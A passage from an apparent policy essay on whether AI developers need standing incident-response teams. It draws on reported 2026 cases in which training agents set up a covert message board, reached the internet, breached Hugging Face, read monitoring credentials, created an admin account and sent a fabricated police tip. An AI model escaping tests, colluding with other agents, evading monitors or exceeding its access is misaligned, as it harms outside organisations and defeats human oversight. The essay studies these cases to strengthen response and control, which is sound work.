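Under the guidance, developers in the response stage should preserve evidence and shut down the undesired activity. They should shut down the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, and have a policy on what to shut down if the monitoring fails or someone tampers with it. Participants in NIST's workshop warned that failures involving agents may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, so automation matters for staffing. Responders have time to get to a computer and find out what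 happened if the automatic stop works, but the company needs someone who can act immediately if it fails, as OpenAI's did in September.

The seventh practice, on recovery, is the most demanding. Before restarting any agents, developers should rebuild their systems from versions they have verified and fix or report the weaknesses the agent exploited. They should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work. They should also check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying what the agent did. Someone must then record the decision to resume and the remaining risk.

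This gives senior leaders, who have to be satisfied with the risk, something concrete to examine before they approve a restart. It also takes a lot of skilled work from people who understand both the training system and the incident. This work has no deadline, so a company can choose those people after the incident has begun. But delay is expensive if large training runs are waiting, so developers have a commercial reason to prepare for recovery, which a reporting deadline does not give them.

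The last three practices are for developers to inform affected parties, the government and, where appropriate, the public. NIST also plans to set up a community of interest on AI incidents and update its general response guide.

### The organisations on the receiving end

The Mitiga executive who criticised the definition of a control incident in TechRadar also objects more broadly that these practices neglect outside victims. The agencies addressed the practices mainly to organisations that train or test agents. Hugging Face, the Australian government's Medicare portal and the other affected organisations were doing neither when the agents reached them. Developers should revoke stolen credentials under their own control, but this leaves each victim to find and cancel the access an agent gained in its systems, and to search for anything the agent left behind.

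Victims may also learn of an incident months after it happens. According to the same article, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. A fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July went undetected for 72 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim could lose the evidence before learning of the incident.

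The objection is a little too strong, because under the eighth practice developers should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those who were not its final target. Developers should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' own responders. There seems to be no time limit, however, so a team busy containing an incident can easily put off contacting victims, and an improvised team may not have assigned the task to anyone. A developer could fix this with little effort by naming a person on each shift to contact affected organisations.

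### What the rules imply for staffing

None of these laws, bills or practices appears to require a standing team. Some official documents are written as if organisations already have one. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, lists specialised response units such as CSIRTs among the intended readers of its guidance on AI incidents. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called on NIST to include AI incidents in existing response doctrine and "response team capabilities", as ExecutiveGov reports. But most existing teams are computer security teams, whose remit may not include model behaviour.

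California's 24-hour deadline is the shortest in the table, and a company can meet it with four people on call at any time. It needs someone who can judge whether an alert points to an imminent risk of death or serious injury, someone who can authorise the notice, and a stand-in for each. If nobody serves more than one week in three, the company needs a pool of about 12 people, all of whom can have other jobs. It would also want a way to reach specialists.

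Staffing a desk around the clock is a much heavier commitment. A week has 168 hours, so a single post takes at least five employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays or illness. Neither SB 53 nor the European code appears to require this. A company needs even less cover to meet a 72-hour deadline, because it could discover an incident at six on Friday evening and wait until Monday to report it.

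Deadlines like California's also have a weakness, because the clock starts only when the developer discovers the incident. A company with nobody watching at the weekend may not discover a Saturday incident until Monday, so its deadline would fall later than that of a company with good weekend cover. The European code reduces this problem by requiring signatories to look for incidents. The Kill Switch Act would partly avoid it, since a shutdown order could arrive at any hour, and the company would need an engineer able to carry it out and probably a lawyer to read it.

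The law gives developers a reason to keep a few people on call, but little reason to have them respond quickly. California's strictest deadline is 24 hours, while OpenAI set itself a 30-minute limit for assessing its most severe alerts. A developer that wants to stop an agent while it is still active has to plan for a faster response than the law requires.

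## Does a standing team respond sooner?

Speed is the usual reason people give for keeping a permanent response team. Their argument has three premises:

- The harm from an incident grows the longer the incident lasts.
- A standing team shortens the time before someone stops it.
- The time saved is long enough to prevent a significant part of the harm.

Most people would agree that a prepared team starts work sooner than an unprepared one. It is harder to tell whether the hours saved affect the outcome much.

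O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) made an early version of this argument for the most capable AI models in *Deployment corrections*. They recommended that developers "establish or grow dedicated teams" to plan how to restrict or withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. They suggested modelling these teams on the security operations centre, a team that typically watches an organisation's systems around the clock, though they thought the right arrangement might vary between companies. One difficulty they listed is that automated systems can fail rapidly, which leaves a company little time to work out who decides and what the options are.

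In one of their imagined cases, journalists discover that people are using a company's model to destabilise a small country. The operations centre learns of this from the news. Its manager alerts the head of security and arranges an emergency meeting, and the team follows a playbook for this kind of misuse. The permanent team saves time because it knows whom to call and what to do, but a company without such a team could also have learned of the misuse from the news.

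The Frontier Model Forum, which also favours designated teams, argued in May 2026 that companies with playbooks, tested escalation procedures and existing relationships with outside experts are better placed than those that build them under pressure. It thought companies' investment in designated staff should match the number and severity of the incidents they expect.

Neither publication estimates how much time a standing team saves. OpenAI has published times for many of the steps in the July 2026 incident, so a rough estimate is possible.

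### Five parts of delay

The time between the start of an incident and its end has five parts, and a standing team affects them unequally.

| Part of the delay | It ends when | What a standing team can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A person or a monitoring system notices something | Little directly, though it can maintain monitors and search old records |
| Recognition | Someone understands roughly what is happening and that it needs a response | Some, if reports from the whole company reach it |
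| Assembly | The people needed are at work on it | Most of it |
| Decision | Someone with authority orders a stop | Most of it if the team has that authority, otherwise little |
| Execution | The activity has actually stopped | Some, if the team has tested its tools |

In practice the parts overlap. Responders may recognise one problem, deal with it, and discover days later that it belonged to something larger.

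A standing team is most certain to save time in assembly, because the company already knows whom to call. An on-call rota saves most of the same time. How much this matters depends on how long the rest of the incident lasts. If an incident goes unnoticed for three weeks and the team then needs three hours to assemble, eliminating those three hours shortens the incident by less than 1%. If monitoring catches the same incident within ten minutes, the three hours make up nearly all of its length.

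### The July incident, step by step

On May 12, two months before the breach, an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared internal system at OpenAI, and others began using the system as a message board. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet from places where they should have had no access. An internal team noticed examples of both around that time.

On Saturday, June 27, a security monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research network. On-call staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skills, whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) counts the alert among several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

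The agents' activity then brought down the system that held the message board, and responders opened a security incident on Sunday, July 5, at 19:50. (All times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of San Francisco in summer.) They had a rebuilt system running about five and a half hours later. Testing resumed on July 7, and agents reached the internet again just after midnight.

The agents' commands ran on Hugging Face's servers from 16:07 on July 11. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's own alert came at 12:03 on Sunday, July 19, and its responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials in the files they had preserved and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI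 server in its own investigation. The two companies had linked the breach to OpenAI within about a day of OpenAI's alert.

| From | To | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Internal team notices odd agent activity, about May 26 | OpenAI opens a security incident, July 5 | About 40 days |
| On-call staff advise against stopping, June 27 | OpenAI opens a security incident, July 5 | 8 days |
| OpenAI opens a security incident, July 5, 19:50 | First commands run at Hugging Face, July 11, 16:07 | 5 days 20 hours |
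| First commands run at Hugging Face, July 11, 16:07 | OpenAI's alert, July 19, 12:03 | 7 days 20 hours |
| OpenAI's alert, July 19, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping tests, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

About 54 days passed between the first sighting and the July 19 alert. The first stops came five and a half hours after the alert, a delay equal to about 0.4% of the whole period. Even an instant response to the alert would not have helped Hugging Face, because the last recorded action there was nearly six days before the alert.

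Most of the 54 days went on recognising the incident and getting what one group knew to another. People at OpenAI had seen the behaviour in May. On Saturday, June 27, the monitoring worked and staff were available to investigate, but they advised letting the test continue. On July 5 responders repaired what they could see, but the leaders of that response did not know about the message board. Detection was the main problem only from July 11. The July 19 alert concerned a separate intrusion by agents into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's published timeline shows no earlier alert about the attack on Hugging Face.

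OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it wrote "should" instead of "could", and said that weaknesses in how it escalated the early signals had contributed to the incident.

This chronology depends heavily on OpenAI's own account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on six days at the company's premises, but it did not cover OpenAI's response process, and the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Reuters's July reporting is consistent with OpenAI's account. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), the agency found that staff began to see signs of the escape only over the weekend of July 18 and 19. OpenAI has not disclosed whether or when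 the May team told anyone what it had seen. The 40 days may therefore include time when nobody had reported it and time when nobody had acted on a report.

### What an earlier alert would have changed

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, in which software reads a model's written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company had this kind of monitoring before July but did not run it on these tests. The estimate may be slightly optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at catching such behaviour.

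If the estimate is right, though, the team did not need to be especially fast. Even if responders had taken as long as they did on July 19, they would have begun stopping the tests with more than 18 hours to spare. A company in that position gains much more from the earlier alert than from a quicker team.

This assumes that the people who got the alert would have stopped the tests. On June 27, on-call staff received an alert, investigated it correctly and decided not to stop them. Staff paged about agents seeking the answers to a test might have made the same decision, particularly a security engineer who knew that models often look for shortcuts. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has since made a pause the default for the most severe alerts. That change affects the decision to pause more than it affects how quickly a team assembles, and a company can adopt it with any form of team.

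### How quickly the harm grew

Some evidence supports the premise that harm grows when the response is delayed. METR reports that more than 50 agents joined the July message board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 had taken part by the end of July 13, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI found that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level control over several groups of machines.

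The growth was uneven, however, and it slowed without anyone at OpenAI intervening. Many of the agents' runs ended early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity on the message board had dropped sharply by the end of the next day. Responding an hour sooner could therefore have prevented much more damage on July 11 than on July 14.

The five-and-a-half-hour delay on July 19 gave agents time to do harm. At 14:43, two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 16:48 they had created an administrator account for themselves, which responders deleted about eight hours later. If the 30-minute rule had existed and someone had received a page at once, the tests should have stopped by about 12:35, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

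The delay in halting the tests is the incident's best evidence that a standing team would respond sooner. The alert came at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, and the company began halting them at 10:37. OpenAI has not disclosed who was on duty or how it spent those hours, so it is unclear whether it was waiting for people to wake up. Its responders spent part of the time investigating before they connected the alert to the hacking test. Halting the tests may also have taken time, since OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests of a given type throughout the company. Having a team already assembled could therefore have saved at most five and a half hours, and possibly much less.

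Another kind of harm grew over weeks. The agents that set up the new message board on July 8 ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI's later review of one training run behind that model found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on, and that some training had rewarded models for exploiting their surroundings. So the company may have been teaching the model this behaviour while nobody recognised the problem. A response team that answers alerts within minutes can do little about this unless somebody has recognised that the behaviour deserves an alert.

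The delay did little lasting damage outside OpenAI. The only customer content the agents accessed at Hugging Face was five datasets connected with hacking tests, according to the company's own summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). But Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have had much worse consequences. A delay of a few hours there might lead to several deaths, so the case for paying people to be ready would be stronger.

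### Hugging Face's weekend

Hugging Face faced the same agents with fewer warnings and responded faster than OpenAI did. The first commands ran on its servers on a Saturday, and the last action the company recorded came about 46 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, July 13, after its security team had cut off network access. By Thursday the company had closed the weaknesses the agents used, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing its credentials and published an account. Booth reports that it had also gone to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible.

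According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intrusion was first detected by software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company then tried to analyse the agents' actions with commercial AI models, but they refused much of the work. It switched to other models and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

But several of the company's security tools had already raised alerts during the attack, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's technical report. It explains that the alerts were rated too low in severity and that nobody connected them in time. Breached.Company instead reads the report as saying that the tools did connect the signals, but that the result was rated too low. On either reading, the delay came mainly from slow recognition, as it did at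 OpenAI, but it lasted days instead of weeks.

The weekend timing also played a part. According to noze's daily figures, about two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 actions took place on the Saturday and Sunday, some of them in systems outside Hugging Face. One of the company's first improvements was to change its alerting so that a severe alert now reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that weekend cover had not been working well.

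In this case, someone ready to act on a Saturday could have prevented much of the intrusion, provided the alert was severe enough to reach them. That is a good argument for weekend cover, which an on-call rota can supply, but a weaker one for a full-time team, since full-time staff who work Monday to Friday would also have missed the attack.

### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic found its incidents only when it went looking for them. Alspach's (2026) *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* reports that the company began reviewing the records of its own hacking tests on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that it stopped such tests the same day, found three incidents on July 24 and told the affected organisations on July 27. The earliest incident dated from April,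 so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks.

Anthropic's staff needed about a day once they started looking. The delay occurred because Anthropic had no alert to respond to and started looking only after a competitor's disclosure. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Suspends Cyber Evaluations After Finding Claude Accessed Real Company Systems*, two of the three organisations had not noticed either. In one incident, a model uploaded malicious software to a public code library, whose own security system removed it after about an hour.

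A team that waits for alerts would also have waited from April to July. A permanent team could have helped if it had used its quiet weeks to review old test records. However, a company could schedule the same review every month without a response team, and Anthropic's review suggests that such a review need not take long.

TechRadar reported delays of 72 days to about four months at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These are harder to use as evidence about teams, because most of them combine the time before the developer knew with the time it took to tell anyone. Anthropic notified the victims three days after finding its incidents, which at least suggests that notification can be quick.

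OpenAI's second incident, in September, went very differently.

| Incident | Before the developer noticed | From noticing to stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests | 12 to 16 weeks, for the earliest case | Testing had already stopped |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Nearly 8 days from the first commands | 5 hours 34 minutes to begin |
| OpenAI's search exercise, September | About 15 minutes | About 2 hours 30 minutes |

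In September a human reviewer was at work three minutes after the alert. Detection and the arrival of the first responder together took less than 20 minutes. Almost nine-tenths of the total time passed after that, while staff recognised what was happening, decided what to do and shut the run down by hand.

Judging by the July figures, a quicker team would have made little difference, largely because OpenAI learned of the attack so late. As monitoring improves, more of the remaining delay comes from recognising the incident, deciding what to do and carrying it out, all of which a well-prepared team with the right authority can do faster. The case for readiness was fairly weak for OpenAI in July but considerably stronger by September.

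This still does not show that the team must be full-time. The reviewer who looked at the September alert within three minutes was already there, but probably lacked some combination of the knowledge to judge the alert, permission to act on it and a working stop mechanism. A company could give all of these to people on a rota, although the knowledge may be hard to spread among a dozen engineers who each serve one week in three.

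### Would a wider remit have joined the signals?

Supporters of standing teams can reply that the July calculation assumes too narrow a team. If the weeks were spent recognising the problem, they might say, OpenAI needed a permanent team responsible for model behaviour as well as security. That team would have received the May sighting and had it on file when the June 27 alert arrived, and would have had both on file on July 5. A team assembled for each incident has no such records unless someone has left them where the next team will look.

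The potential gain is large. On July 5, the first commands at Hugging Face were still almost six days away. If responders had understood that agents had been communicating and reaching the internet since May, and had kept the tests off for longer than two days, they would probably have prevented the breach. Assembling the team faster could not have done that. OpenAI partly agrees with the diagnosis. It observed after the incident that agents' behaviour does not always fit existing categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take several kinds of specialist.

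Still, a wider remit may not have been enough. The on-call staff who investigated on June 27 were already part of a standing arrangement, and they found the message board. Eight days later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it, or at least did not understand its importance. This looks like a failure to pass information along within the response function. A permanent team can fail in the same way whenever shifts change, and a good handover note might have helped as much as a new department.

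A team with a wide remit would also receive many reports. Models that look for shortcuts in their tasks are a familiar problem, and OpenAI describes dealing with them as a constant effort. In May, an agent that left notes in a shared system could easily have seemed like another example. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results, and those are only the cases that outsiders know about. The team would need rules for deciding which reports matter, and these are hard to get right, as OpenAI's under-graded alerts showed in September.

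Even if the team had recognised the problem, someone would have had to accept the consequences of stopping. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security measures followed. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the company, but the account comes from the newspaper, whose reporters had seen the messages. If it is accurate, the delay in responding came entirely from the executives' decision, and a standing team that made the same argument to them might have received the same answer.

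OpenAI's main remedy is to add a procedure for misaligned behaviour to its existing response plan, with set triggers for escalating a report, a more specific list of the teams that must take part, and clearer rules on who may stop or restart a run. It has not announced a new full-time team. A company has reasons to prefer changing procedures to hiring staff, so this is weak evidence about what would work best, but it suggests that the people who investigated the failure did not blame a shortage of responders.

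The reply seems stronger for July 5 than for June 27. On July 5 responders were already taking the problem seriously and tests had stopped, so knowing about the six weeks of earlier activity could well have persuaded them to keep the tests stopped and investigate further. On June 27 the staff who advised against stopping knew about the message board and were not alarmed. They might have judged it differently if they had also known that agents had been getting onto the internet since May, but nobody can be sure.

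If that is right, the work most worth making permanent is reading reports of strange agent behaviour from across the company and noticing when several describe the same thing. This work requires continuity, and people with other jobs can easily neglect it. It needs only a few permanent staff, and a rota can cover alerts at five on a Sunday morning, as long as whoever answers can see what the permanent staff already know.

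## Can a team assembled for the incident work as well?

Perhaps a company should wait for an incident and then pick the best people to handle it. If a model in training behaves in a way nobody at the company has seen before, the researchers who designed its training are the people most likely to understand it, and nobody could have said beforehand which of them the company would need. A permanent response team would have to call them in anyway, and might first lose a day treating the event as a familiar problem.

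This argument for ad hoc teams depends on three claims: a novel incident needs experts whom no one could name beforehand, those experts are the people who built the system, and a permanent team tends to force new events into familiar categories. All three are partly true, but they support ad hoc teams less strongly than they seem to.

Nobody can foresee the cause of a novel incident, or therefore who will be able to explain it. This is a good reason to choose investigators after an incident begins, but not first responders, whose tasks hardly depend on the cause. They must stop the agent, cut off its access, save the records and find out whom it has affected. Shutting down OpenAI's September run by hand, for example, would have been the same job whatever had led the agent outside. A company can also list experts by system instead of by incident, since every training run has someone in charge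 of it.

Research on surgery supports the second claim. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) studied cardiac surgeons who operate at more than one hospital. Surgeons' results at a hospital improved with the number of operations they had recently performed there, but not significantly with the number they had performed elsewhere. Some of their skill apparently came from knowing the particular hospital. By analogy, an excellent responder who has never worked with a developer's training system may be much less useful than a researcher who works with it every day.

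However, the people who built a system also have reasons to think well of it. They may want the run to continue, and they may have seen so many models take odd shortcuts that one more does not alarm them. The company also does not have to wait for an incident to choose them. It can include researchers from each major training run in an on-call rota or in the reserve of a core-and-reserve team.

OpenAI's July incident lends some support to the third claim, because responders opened a case for an outage, fixed the outage, and missed what the agents' behaviour meant. But an ad hoc team has the same weakness when its members are chosen. Whoever picks them has to guess what kind of incident it is, and someone who sees an outage will call infrastructure engineers. A fixed list that always includes someone who understands model behaviour does not depend on that guess.

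A team drawn from several disciplines can still fail to adapt. *Shots Fired! Switching Between Practices in Police Work* examines a 2011 murder in Amsterdam. A large, multidisciplinary police team had a man under surveillance when someone shot him dead, and the team failed to switch from watching to making an arrest. The study attributes this to uncertain relationships within the team, poor information flow, communications technology, the team's composition and obstructions at the scene. According to LSE Business Review (2016), team members in such moments must reinterpret the event from fragments of information while reorganising the team. An AI developer's responders would face much the same problem if an apparent outage turned out to be a break-in at another company.

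Permanent teams need not be rigid. In *Unravelling the Motor of Patterning Work*, Danner-Schröder and Geiger (2016) observed a catastrophe response organisation whose members regarded some of their routines as stable and others as flexible. An AI developer could likewise have a fixed procedure for stopping an agent and a looser one for investigating it.

### How well near-strangers work together

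Even if a company names its responders in advance, they may barely know one another. Much of the research on this problem comes from hospitals. *Variation of in-hospital trauma team staffing* (van Maarseveen, Huijsmans and colleagues, 2022) covers a week of video from a Dutch trauma centre. No two of the 32 resuscitations had the same team. In total, 101 people took part, in teams of about eight, and on average two-thirds of a team had not been on the previous one. Most of the variation was among nurses, technicians and anaesthetists, though, and only three trauma surgeons appeared all week.

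*Coordination in Fast-Response Organizations* (Faraj and Xiao, 2006) describes how staff at another trauma centre worked under these conditions. For ordinary cases they relied on protocols, shared knowledge and "plug-and-play teaming", in which anyone trained for a position can fill it. When something unexpected happened, they challenged one another's judgements, worked out together what was happening, stepped into one another's jobs and sometimes broke protocol. These practices caused friction because people from different specialties saw the problem differently, had reputations to protect and could be blamed.

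The study looks closely at a single centre, so it can show how such teams cope but not how much each practice helps. AI developers probably face the same friction. An on-call engineer may find it hard to tell a senior researcher she has never met that the researcher's training run is dangerous, especially if stopping it will delay a product.

*Team Scaffolds* (Valentine and Edmondson, 2015) measured the effects of giving more structure to American hospital staff who barely knew each other. At first, any free nurse in the emergency department picked up a patient's chart, followed by any free junior doctor and then any free senior doctor. The roles were clear, but staff had to go and look to find out who else was treating the patient. The hospital then divided the department into four "pods", each with its own beds, patients and set of positions, usually for three nurses, one or two junior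 doctors and one senior doctor. The people in those positions kept changing, and a pod's entire staff could change within five hours. Staff sometimes worked together for an hour before introducing themselves.

The researchers used 18 months of records containing 42,595 observations, each covering one nurse or doctor on one day. Patients' average time in the department fell from about eight hours to about five, even though the department was treating more patients per member of staff. Deaths and most other measures of quality did not change significantly. Each person worked with about 13 colleagues a day instead of 17, and this accounted for 38% of the improvement. In interviews, staff said they now knew whom to ask and felt jointly responsible for their patients.

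This is good evidence that strangers can work together better without becoming a permanent team. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the hospital had been performing so badly that a national group regarded it as an outlier. It also standardised procedures, added computer alerts and gave everyone at least one training shift at the same time. The pods competed with one another, and some nurses said that help between pods declined. Something similar could happen if an AI developer gave its security and alignment staff separate incidents to manage.

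*Expecting the Unexpected?* (Bechky and Okhuysen, 2011) compares police tactical teams with film crews, both of which face surprises more often than most organisations. According to a summary by True Faith HR (2011), a human resources blog, Bechky and Okhuysen observed and interviewed 18 police officers, 12 of whom had served for more than five years, and followed four film productions. Both groups adapted by exchanging roles, changing their routines or reordering their work. When a marksman missed in one police operation, the officers waiting outside immediately switched, without discussion, to a forced entry they had rehearsed.

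The officers improvised by switching to another routine they all knew. Film crews are closer to an ad hoc team, because each production hires a crew and then disbands it. But jobs such as camera operator are much the same on every set, so crew members share an understanding of what their colleagues do and what comes next. AI incident response doesn't have standard jobs like these yet, so if a company assembles six researchers on a Sunday, even brilliant ones may not know which of them should save the logs.

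The hospital teams were not strictly ad hoc either, since their members were already on a rota. The research therefore supports on-call rotas with changing staff more than it supports teams assembled from scratch. City Hospital's original system also shows that clear professional roles may not be enough, even when everyone is on duty.

### What familiarity adds

Teams whose members have worked together before still seem to do better. Miller's *Shared Experience in Trauma Teams Links Directly to Improved Patient Outcomes* describes a study by Linda Argote and five colleagues of 121 filmed resuscitations in Pittsburgh. Teams whose members had worked together more often had a stronger sense of "who knows what", which helped them quickly pass a task to the right person. After the researchers allowed for injuries, team size, individual experience and workload, patients of teams with a strong sense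 of who knew what spent 1.9 fewer days in intensive care and 3.3 fewer days in hospital than patients of teams without it.

Teams that had worked together also did better in smaller experiments and hospital records. In one experiment that van Maarseveen and colleagues review, 46 trainees worked through three simulated trauma cases. Teamwork scores rose by 9% in teams that stayed together and by 4.9% in teams that changed each time. Clinical performance improved by 15.2% in the stable teams and 8.7% in the changing ones, although the second gain was not statistically significant. In 6,707 records of gynaecological operations, the odds of a complication were about twice as high with an unfamiliar team. But the lead surgeon rated the team's familiarity after the operation, so a bad result could have affected the rating.

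Responders at an AI developer would find it difficult to build familiarity through incidents alone. In the Pittsburgh study, each pair of team members had worked together on about 10 previous resuscitations on average, according to Argote and Kahn in *Study links trauma team familiarity to shorter ICU stays, better outcomes*. If a developer has four serious incidents a year, two full-time responders who attend all of them would need two and a half years to reach 10. Two engineers who are each on call one week in three, on independent schedules, would both be on duty for only one incident in nine and would need more than 22 years. Ten isn't a threshold, and full-time colleagues have the advantage of also getting to know each other between incidents. But on-call engineers who did a monthly exercise together could work together 10 times in under a year.

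Some differences between hospitals and AI developers favour the assembled team, and others count against it. Engineers at a developer may already know one another from ordinary projects. A response can also last for weeks, so people who meet at the start have time to become a functioning team within days. However, a nurse has performed her part of a resuscitation many times, while a researcher may be responding to her first incident. Valentine and Edmondson also point out that emergency departments divide work clearly between doctors and nurses and need to pool knowledge less than, for example, product development teams do. They note that mixed teams have had less consistent success in product development. Stopping an agent that has left its task is closer to emergency care, while investigating why it did so is probably closer to product development.

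### What an assembled team needs beforehand

The most useful preparation is a set of fixed roles that different people can fill. In *A case study of factor influencing role*, Rankin, Dahlbäck and Lundberg (2013) studied a response team whose members had to do jobs outside their professional training. Performance fell, which they attributed to gaps in language and subject knowledge and to poorly organised tasks. They recommend training people for a second role and agreeing how members will change roles. For an AI developer, this could mean that a security engineer also learns how to stop a training run, and that everyone on the call is told when she takes over that job.

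A team also needs a shared vocabulary. A security engineer might call an agent "contained" once it has lost network access, while the engineer who runs the training system might think the word means the agent has stopped running. If neither notices the difference, the agent could keep working inside the company for another hour. Short definitions of "paused", "stopped" and "contained", together with the severity levels, would prevent this mistake.

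Everyone should already know where to meet. This can be a permanent telephone conference or chat room, provided it does not depend on systems the agent may have reached. In July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, so a developer can't assume its ordinary internal systems are safe to use during a control incident. Responders also need a way to confirm who has joined.

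The number of people matters too. Succar, Lunardia and colleagues, in *Trauma video review analysis*, reviewed 77 trauma cases in which a median of 17 people were present at the start. Resuscitations took longer when more people came and went. Serious cases may attract more people, so this movement may not have caused the delay, but it is sensible to keep observers out of the channel where responders are working. A second channel can carry updates for executives and other departments.

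Handover notes matter more for an assembled team than for a permanent one, because members of an assembled team take what they know back to other departments. A useful note would state what has happened, what the responders have stopped, what they still do not understand and who is following up each question. It should also list unexplained observations, since an agent's message board can look unimportant until someone connects it with another report. Handovers also work better if people do not all leave at once. The hospital pods changed their whole staff within hours but staggered the shifts, so someone who already knew the patients was always present.

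### Exercises

Exercises range from tabletops, in which people discuss what they would do in a scenario, to drills, in which they carry out the steps with real tools. A tabletop can reveal that two people each expect the other to call the lawyer, but the team has to try the call in a drill to find out that the number is out of date.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with companies, federal agencies and international partners, according to its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Participants practised sharing information and examined how companies respond to an incident with several stages. In the second exercise, CISA tested a draft playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that use AI. Testing a draft is sensible because participants can still change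 any steps that don't work.

CISA has published the scenarios so that others can use them. But its account of the series describes only the aims, and offers no evidence that participants responded better afterwards. Both exercises concerned cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, so a developer would need to adapt the material to practise for an agent that leaves its task without an attacker's involvement.

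In October 2026 Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a catastrophic incident. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* lists among the scenarios a cyberattack that disrupts banking, power or water, and a swarm of agents escaping an internal test. OpenAI confirmed that its teams discuss a range of scenarios in preparedness exercises, while Anthropic declined to comment. Ya Libnan's copy of the Axios report, *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), says the planning is mainly about the political aftermath and educating members of Congress.

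That is reasonable work for executives, but it tests different people and skills than incident response does. A company could prepare an excellent briefing for Congress and still have nobody who can stop an agent at five on a Sunday morning. OpenAI's brief statement doesn't make clear whether its exercises also cover that. Z.ai's reported emergency drill and rollback test are closer to what responders need.

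Fairly good evidence suggests that practice improves teamwork in simulations. In the experiment with 46 trainees, teamwork improved over three cases even in the teams that kept changing. *Learning about stress from building, drilling and flying*, a review of research outside medicine, reports that teams whose members had got to know each other in earlier training performed better in a stressful simulation. *Checklist- and algorithm-based simulation training produce comparable improvements* describes a 2026 trial that randomly assigned groups of trauma staff to two kinds of simulation training. Both improved members' shared understanding of their teamwork by about the same amount, so the format may matter less than holding the exercise.

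Evidence from real emergencies is thinner. *Leadership and Teamwork in Trauma and Resuscitation* lists a study in which a 28-day military course improved the organisation of trauma teams, but the study had only 30 participants and two cases, and compared them only before and after the course. At the American emergency department, waiting times began to fall when staff started training for the pods, but they were learning a new system at the same time. None of these studies involved AI developers. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked response frameworks and playbooks third among security measures for cost-effectiveness. The ranking is informed opinion, not a measurement, and some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services. It also concerns writing playbooks more than rehearsing them.

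A developer should hold exercises without waiting for better evidence, because they are cheap and the simulation results are consistent enough to justify them. It should also time the exercises to collect that evidence. In an unannounced drill, staff could send an alert about a harmless agent early on a Sunday and measure how long the responders take to stop it. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for its most severe alerts would be a natural standard. If the responders take two hours, the company can find out whether they spent the time waiting for people, arguing about the alert or looking for the right command.

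The scenario should sometimes be misleading. For example, it could begin as an ordinary outage and only later reveal that agents have been communicating. This would test whether responders can change their minds, which the police in Amsterdam found hard. Ishak (2012), in *Time Out*, used 31 interviews and 55 hours of observation to study how fire crews, tactical police and emergency medical teams learn to improvise. Their training combined simulation and adaptation with debriefing. Companies can easily neglect debriefing once everyone wants to return to normal work, but it gives a team the chance to discover that someone noticed the important clue and didn't mention it.

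### Whom to call when an agent reaches an outside system

Suppose that early on a Sunday, monitoring shows that an agent in training has contacted a computer outside the company. Its task did not require internet access, and nobody yet knows who owns the computer or what the agent did there. The table gives one possible call-out list.

| When | Role | First job | How the company chooses the person |
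|---|---|---|---|
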